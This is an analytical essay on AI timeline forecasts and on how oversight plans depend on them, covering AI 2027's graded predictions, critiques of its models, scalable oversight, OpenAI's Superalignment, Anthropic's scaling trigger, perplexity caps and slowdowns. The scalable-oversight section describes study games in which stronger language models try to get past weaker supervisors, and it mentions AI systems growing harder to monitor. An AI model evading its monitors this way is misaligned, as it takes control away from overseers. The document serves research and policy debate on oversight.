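The group also checks its forecasts by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in its 2025 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI was at that value in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

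OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted. Progress was much slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The average in February 2026 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August it was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the authors included and how they averaged them. They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

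The August count also covered the story's more qualitative predictions. China had not merged its AI companies into one national project, as it does in the story by mid-2026. The leading American companies' systems were less secure than in the story. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind seemed roughly right. AI 2027 was furthest off on public attention to AI, which had grown much less than predicted, at least in the survey its authors had chosen to measure it.

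In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind the scenario. In November, the group put it five months ahead. Some of that change may be real, since coding output and model scores had both risen quickly. But a measure that changes this much in three months is also likely to be very imprecise, and an intelligence explosion depends most on the effect it measures.

The authors chose what to measure and graded their own work, though they publish every prediction and result. A larger limitation is that the scenario's most disputed claims concern 2027. Many people who doubt that AI research will accelerate explosively could still have expected the revenue and test scores of 2025 and 2026, so those results do little to settle the dispute.

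### A curve that reaches infinity

In 2025 the writer titotal published a long critique of the scenario's timelines model, especially its curve for time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic had started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the doublings would take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. Infinitely many of them would add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite at the end of 2028.

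On this curve, AI's current ability has little effect on the forecast date. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, AI needs 13 doublings, or about 34 months, to reach a working year. Starting from 15 seconds, it would need about 39 months. With a constant doubling time, the same difference would delay the date by more than two years. The forecast therefore depended largely on the curve's shape, and METR had too few data points to show that the shape was right.

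The group replies that the horizon has to become infinite eventually if AI will one day do tasks of any length better than people. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling will be 10% quicker.

Lifland had already lengthened the forecast somewhat in May 2025 after other feedback. The December model replaced the old calculation but still had the same problem. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing the setting for whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August change to coding uplift made the forecast depend less on this setting.

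Kwa also built an alternative model with eight adjustable settings instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons and assumes that people must always do some of the research. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest, and labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Automating half the work doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Even so, Kwa's median forecast for 99% automation was 2032.

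Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. An early date therefore doesn't depend on a curve that rises to infinity, though a date as early as 2027 may depend on other optimistic assumptions. Kwa's model isn't fully independent of the group's, since he started from theirs and based his settings partly on other forecasters' work. He also noted that testing his model on past data probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

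### Depending on one company's data

METR's report was the largest single reason for the November change, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind the report. If the industry-wide pace of 1.4 is the better guide, and AI again caused 80% of the increase, AI's effect would be 1.3 instead of 1.7. That would be much less surprising and justify a smaller change.

The authors also used several other sources. Two of these, the staff's reports and the automation figures, don't help much with this problem because they describe Anthropic too. Tests of research taste such as *TasteVal* provide better support because outsiders ran them. But they cover small experiments with clear scores, so they can't confirm that AI has nearly doubled the pace of a whole company.

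Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving the dates earlier but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 rather than just considering it possible. He also thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing this kind of acceleration. His objection also applies to the size of the November revision, because if the evidence had been building gradually, a well-calibrated forecast would have moved more in August.

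Other forecasters moved in the same direction. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher known for arguing that AI would take off slowly, now predicts very rapid progress soon. These changes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes would be, because many of the forecasters were reacting to the same report.

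### Ege Erdil's slower forecast

In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel on November 27, 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

Erdil has long argued that AI research depends on computation as well as on researchers. Copies of an AI can propose and program many more experiments, but they have to share the same chips to run those experiments. In earlier debates, Erdil also argued that major new abilities have come with very large increases in computation, and that AI still lacks several abilities it would need to replace people throughout the economy. If so, progress would depend on building more chips, power plants and data centers, which takes much longer than copying software.

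The AI Futures Model includes this limit but leaves its strength very uncertain. Its 90% range for how much unlimited programming labor would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. At the low end, automating coding couldn't start an intelligence explosion by itself. Research taste would also have to improve greatly, so that a company learned much more from each experiment. A company at the high end could make years of progress in weeks with the chips it already has.

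The group replies that better research taste lets researchers achieve more with scarce computation, as *TasteVal* suggests for small experiments. But if small experiments can't reliably predict what will work in a very large training run, companies will still have to wait for the large runs.

The forecasts differ less than their medians suggest. Erdil's 20% covers the next two years, while the group's 35% to 65% covers the next 13 months. A median of 2040 for full automation is compatible with a substantial chance of an explosion much sooner, because the median depends mostly on what happens without one.

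The group's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI will be ready to score at the end of 2027, unless a substantial slowdown makes it void.

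## How oversight plans depend on these forecasts

People who want to keep control of AI have to prepare before they know which forecast is right. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI may outperform top experts at nearly all intellectual work in about a year, while the median expert on the LEAP panel expects this to take more than two decades. AI companies and researchers have proposed four kinds of plan, which depend on forecasts in different ways: setting a deadline for solving the problem, acting when AI reaches a certain ability, limiting how capable AI may become, and slowing its development.

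### Redoing, checking and judging the work

A person can oversee an AI's work by redoing it, checking the result, or judging how the AI did it. An accountant, for example, can prepare the same tax return independently, check that the AI's figures match the receipts, or read the AI's record of which rules it applied and why.

Redoing an AI's work to check it loses its value once the AI is better than the person checking, because when their answers differ, the person is more likely to be wrong. SecureBio already has this problem with its virology test, where AI models' answers sometimes consistently differ from the experts' answer key.

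Checking an AI's results can still work when checking is easier than doing the work. No mathematician could have redone the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but ordinary programs confirmed it within a day. However, a check covers only what people design it to cover, so software can pass every test its engineers wrote and then fail in a situation they didn't think of.

When an AI's results are hard to check, people have to judge its evidence, reasoning and actions. To do this, they need a complete and honest record that they can understand. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this kind of oversight is getting more difficult with frontier models, the most capable of their time.

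| Work | Can experts still redo it? | Can people check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Famous mathematics problems | No | Yes, if the proof is in Lean |
| Advice on virus experiments | Often not as well as AI | Partly, by running the experiment |
| Difficult diagnoses | Generalists mostly can't | Sometimes, with a further test |
| Week-long software tasks | Yes, but more slowly | Partly, with automatic tests |
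| Choosing research directions | Yes, people still seem to do it better | Often only years later |

AI has made its clearest gains over experts in mathematics, where people can check the results most easily. If gains keep coming first in fields where results are easy to check, people will have some time to develop ways of judging how AI reaches its results before they have to rely on those methods in research strategy or running an organization. If skill transfers strongly from one field to another, they will have much less time.

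The order also matters within a field, and a single date for "software engineering" would hide it. Suppose AI exceeds engineers at writing code in 2027 but at reviewing it only in 2029. For two years, companies would be using code better than their engineers could write, and human reviewers would be the best available check on it. If the order were reversed, companies would have two years to test AI reviewers on code that people still understood.

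### Supervising something more capable

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI whose work they could not do or fully check on their own. Most of these methods use other AI systems to help, so their success depends partly on how well a weaker system can supervise a stronger one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger system that tries to get past it. The study measures ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%, since 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11.

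Engels and colleagues had language models of different abilities play four games. They then calculated how often supervision would succeed in a chain where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises the next. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the calculated success rate was 52% in a debate, 14% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), 10% in a search for a flaw planted in a program, and 9% in a war game. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

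The percentages come from games between language models, so they don't predict how often a company would lose control of a real system. But the difference between 52% and 9% at the same gap suggests the choice of method matters a lot. A company can also combine methods. If two independent checks each catch half of all problems, together they catch 75%, though checks that share a weakness would catch fewer.

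Faster progress can widen the gap between a supervising model and the newest model, even if supervision methods don't get worse. Suppose a company needs six months to study a model before trusting it as a supervisor. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic included a rise from about 15 to about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. At the old pace, a supervisor six months behind the newest model would be about 7.5 points weaker. At the new pace, it would be about 14.5 points weaker, and the company would have to finish its study in about three months to keep the gap at 7.5.

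### A deadline: OpenAI's Superalignment program

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (Leike and Sutskever, 2023) said that superintelligence could arrive this decade, and promised a new team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human safety researcher, then run many copies of it to do most of the remaining work.

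The program lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

A deadline gets work started before there is proof of danger, but it doesn't change when the forecast changes. The four years end in July 2027. If superintelligence arrives before then, even a program on schedule would finish too late. If it arrives in 2040, the early work may still be useful, but a company would have to keep funding it for many years while the danger seemed no closer.

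The plan also relied on a forecast that automated AI researchers would be built early enough to help. OpenAI now aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, eight months after the deadline such a system was supposed to help it meet. A less capable assistant could still have done part of the work. But the program failed before anyone could test either forecast, because OpenAI had set the deadline itself and could abandon it.

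### A trigger: Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A company can tie its safeguards to what AI can do instead of choosing a date for them. Anthropic has done this since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research.

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. In an earlier version, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later clarified the wording because readers could take it to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. The two are very different, since Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work at least four times as fast to double the pace of progress.

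Under the current policy, the pace has doubled if a single year brings as much progress as "one would see in two years at baseline", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic meets the threshold in this way if:

1. It will "observe or expect" the doubling. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
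2. AI's automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing.
3. The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic would also meet the threshold with a single model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to this.

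On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The word "expect" makes the trigger more useful but harder to check. Faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterward. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking it hadn't. If it had, the decision came about four months late, enough time, at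 twice the old pace, for eight months' worth of progress.

The plan was supposed to replace forecasts with measurements, but it ended up depending on a forecast that outsiders can't check as they can a test score. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, or name the models that are supposed to cause it. Anthropic also removed its forecasts for future models from the evidence METR could publish, so the public can't see them.

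Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans to do more security research and test more systematically whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports, which it publishes with some redactions. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

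Tying safeguards to a capability trigger works well when a forecast is years too early, because a company doesn't have to add the most expensive safeguards until AI reaches the trigger. It works less well when the forecast is years too late. When o3 matched the best team of virologists years before forecasters expected, a safeguard that took a year to build would have been a year late if work began only then. If a company also takes four months to notice that AI has reached the trigger, it is unprotected for 16 months. It can avoid this by choosing a trigger that AI should reach 16 months before the dangerous ability, but this requires a forecast of the time between the two.

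Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reviewing plans. For example, if AI completes weeks-long software projects on its own, or automates more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that powerful AI is far away. They are wary of automatic responses to these triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically, partly because people disagreed about what each meant.

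### A cap on how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting AI's ability relative to people's. The goal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is to keep building smarter AI while preserving "humanity's control over its own future". The main principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

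According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limits would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI wants all leading companies to take part so that cautious ones don't fall behind. It says its own pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost".

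The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes calls it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That criticism is too harsh if companies later agree on numerical limits, but the proposal can't restrain any company without them.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next piece of text a 25% chance every time. Its loss is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss, or 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has kept improving in step with AI's abilities, while many benchmarks have become too easy.

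Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, another name for the loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what these will be and says companies may not be testing for them yet. He wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) presents his proposal at length and includes a practical objection.

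Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.63. A limit triggered by a loss below 0.7 per token would then apply only to the second model. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character instead.

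Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Loss measures only the initial training on text, which comes before reinforcement learning.

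A limit based only on loss would have applied equally to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Companies held at the limit could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was raised.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable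 models overall.

If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. A level of ability that was one year away would then take about two years, or between 16 months and almost three years across Ivanov's range. The result might not hold, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of training and would probably progress faster than in Ivanov's data. They might also cheat, and Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

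A cap doesn't require an accurate forecast of dates. If AI advances more slowly than expected, companies reach the limit later and lose little in the meantime. If it advances faster, they reach the limit sooner, which is when they need it. But if a forecast predicts too late a date, companies may think they have years to negotiate and exceed a sensible limit before agreeing on it. A cap does require a forecast of which abilities will appear at which level of perplexity, which Pachocki admits he can't make.

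### Slower development

Governments could also slow AI development to give safety research time to catch up. The AI Futures Project published two sets of ideas for doing this in the summer of 2026. It called the first, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "the least bad plan we currently know of". It published the second, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August and described it as tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

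How much AI development would need to slow depends on the forecast. If oversight methods need three more years of work and AI would exceed top experts in one year at the present pace, slowing development to a third of that pace would give just enough time to finish the methods.

Now suppose the forecast was four years too early, so that AI would have taken five years without a slowdown. The methods would have been ready in time anyway. If the government ends the slowdown as soon as they are ready, AI makes one year's worth of progress in the first three years and needs four more, so it arrives after seven years instead of five. Any medical or scientific benefits also arrive two years late. If the government keeps the slowdown in place until AI arrives, the delay is ten years.

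If the forecast is too late, governments may not act in time. A law that takes a year to pass can't slow a development that is six months away. To pass it in time, legislators would have to act on a forecast well before the evidence was conclusive.

National rules are also limited because companies in other countries can continue. If foreign competitors are six months behind and keep their present pace while American companies work at a third of theirs, the competitors gain two-thirds of a month every month and catch up in nine months. The slowdown in the example needs three years, so it would require an agreement with other countries or rules that also slow their companies.

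A slowdown also affects how people should judge the forecast that led to it. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict. Early dates can attract investment, which speeds AI up, or alarm governments into slowing it down. If a warning about 2028 leads to rules that delay the event until 2032, the warning may look like a false alarm even though it was accurate when made. The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by assuming in its forecasts that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown.

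### Whether to prepare before the median date

Governments and companies can decide whether to prepare for AI that exceeds human experts without settling when it will arrive. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit of money, and being unprepared when the AI arrives causes a loss of 10 units, all of which preparation would prevent. If the chance of arrival during the period is p, the expected loss from not preparing is 10p. This is more than the cost of preparing when p is above 10%.

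| Forecast | Chance | Expected cost of not preparing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, AI better than top experts before 2028 | 35% to 65% | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| Erdil, explosion that produces such AI before 2029 | 20% | 2 |
| LEAP experts, AGI by 2039 | about 20% | 2 |
| An invented skeptic, by 2030 | 4% | 0.4 |

The forecasts cover different events and periods, so the rows don't show who expects the most danger. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and the LEAP experts' figures imply an overall median of about 2057 for AGI, but both forecasts still justify preparing at these costs. Only the invented skeptic should wait, because the decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 10%.

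The example makes preparing look better than it often is. Sarma and colleagues write that rules written too early can favor large companies that can afford to comply, discourage publicly available models, and hold back the use of AI for defense. Such rules may also prevent research without anyone knowing what was lost. Planners can easily underestimate these harms because they are spread out and hard to measure.

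Preparations may also be wrong for the AI that arrives. A team that fixed its methods in 2023 would have planned for models that answered at once, and reasoning models appeared the next year. The calculation can include both problems:

| Assumption | Preparing pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| Preparation always works and has no other cost | 10% |
| It works only half the time | 20% |
| It always works, but premature rules cost another 2 if the AI doesn't arrive | 25% |
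| It works half the time, and premature rules cost another 2 | 43% |

In the last row, preparing has an expected cost of 1 + 2(1 − p) + 5p, where 5p is the expected harm from preparation failing half the time. This is less than 10p only when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. A forecast of 20% no longer justifies preparing, and the AI Futures Project's range includes values both above and below 43%.

The assumed harm matters just as much. If the harm from being unprepared is set at 1,000 instead of 10, preparing is worthwhile at a chance of only 0.1% under the simplest assumptions. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution, since someone can always point to a small chance of catastrophe. The calculation is more useful for comparing particular preparations than for deciding whether to prepare in general.

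Sarma and colleagues list preparations that are useful whenever AI arrives: technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. These belong near the top of the table because they have little downside if AI arrives late and can adapt to unexpected kinds of AI. Strict near-term safety requirements belong nearer the bottom because they make sense mainly if AI arrives soon.

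For these riskier measures, waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit, and there is an even chance that another year of evidence will show it to be unnecessary. Waiting then saves 0.5 units on average. Suppose also that AI arriving before the rule is in place would do 10 units of harm. If the chance of arrival during that year is 3%, waiting adds an expected harm of 0.3, so waiting is better. If the chance is 10%, the added harm is 1, and the government should act now. Two forecasters with the same median arrival date can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one of them sees a higher chance of arrival in the coming year.

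Waiting for evidence before acting works only if the government can then act quickly. Sarma and colleagues would let economic policy respond to job losses that have already happened, but they note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programs take years of legislation to set up. For dangerous abilities, they recommend assuming the shorter plausible timelines and testing models before release. They think annual assessments would be too slow if such abilities could arrive in the late 2020s.
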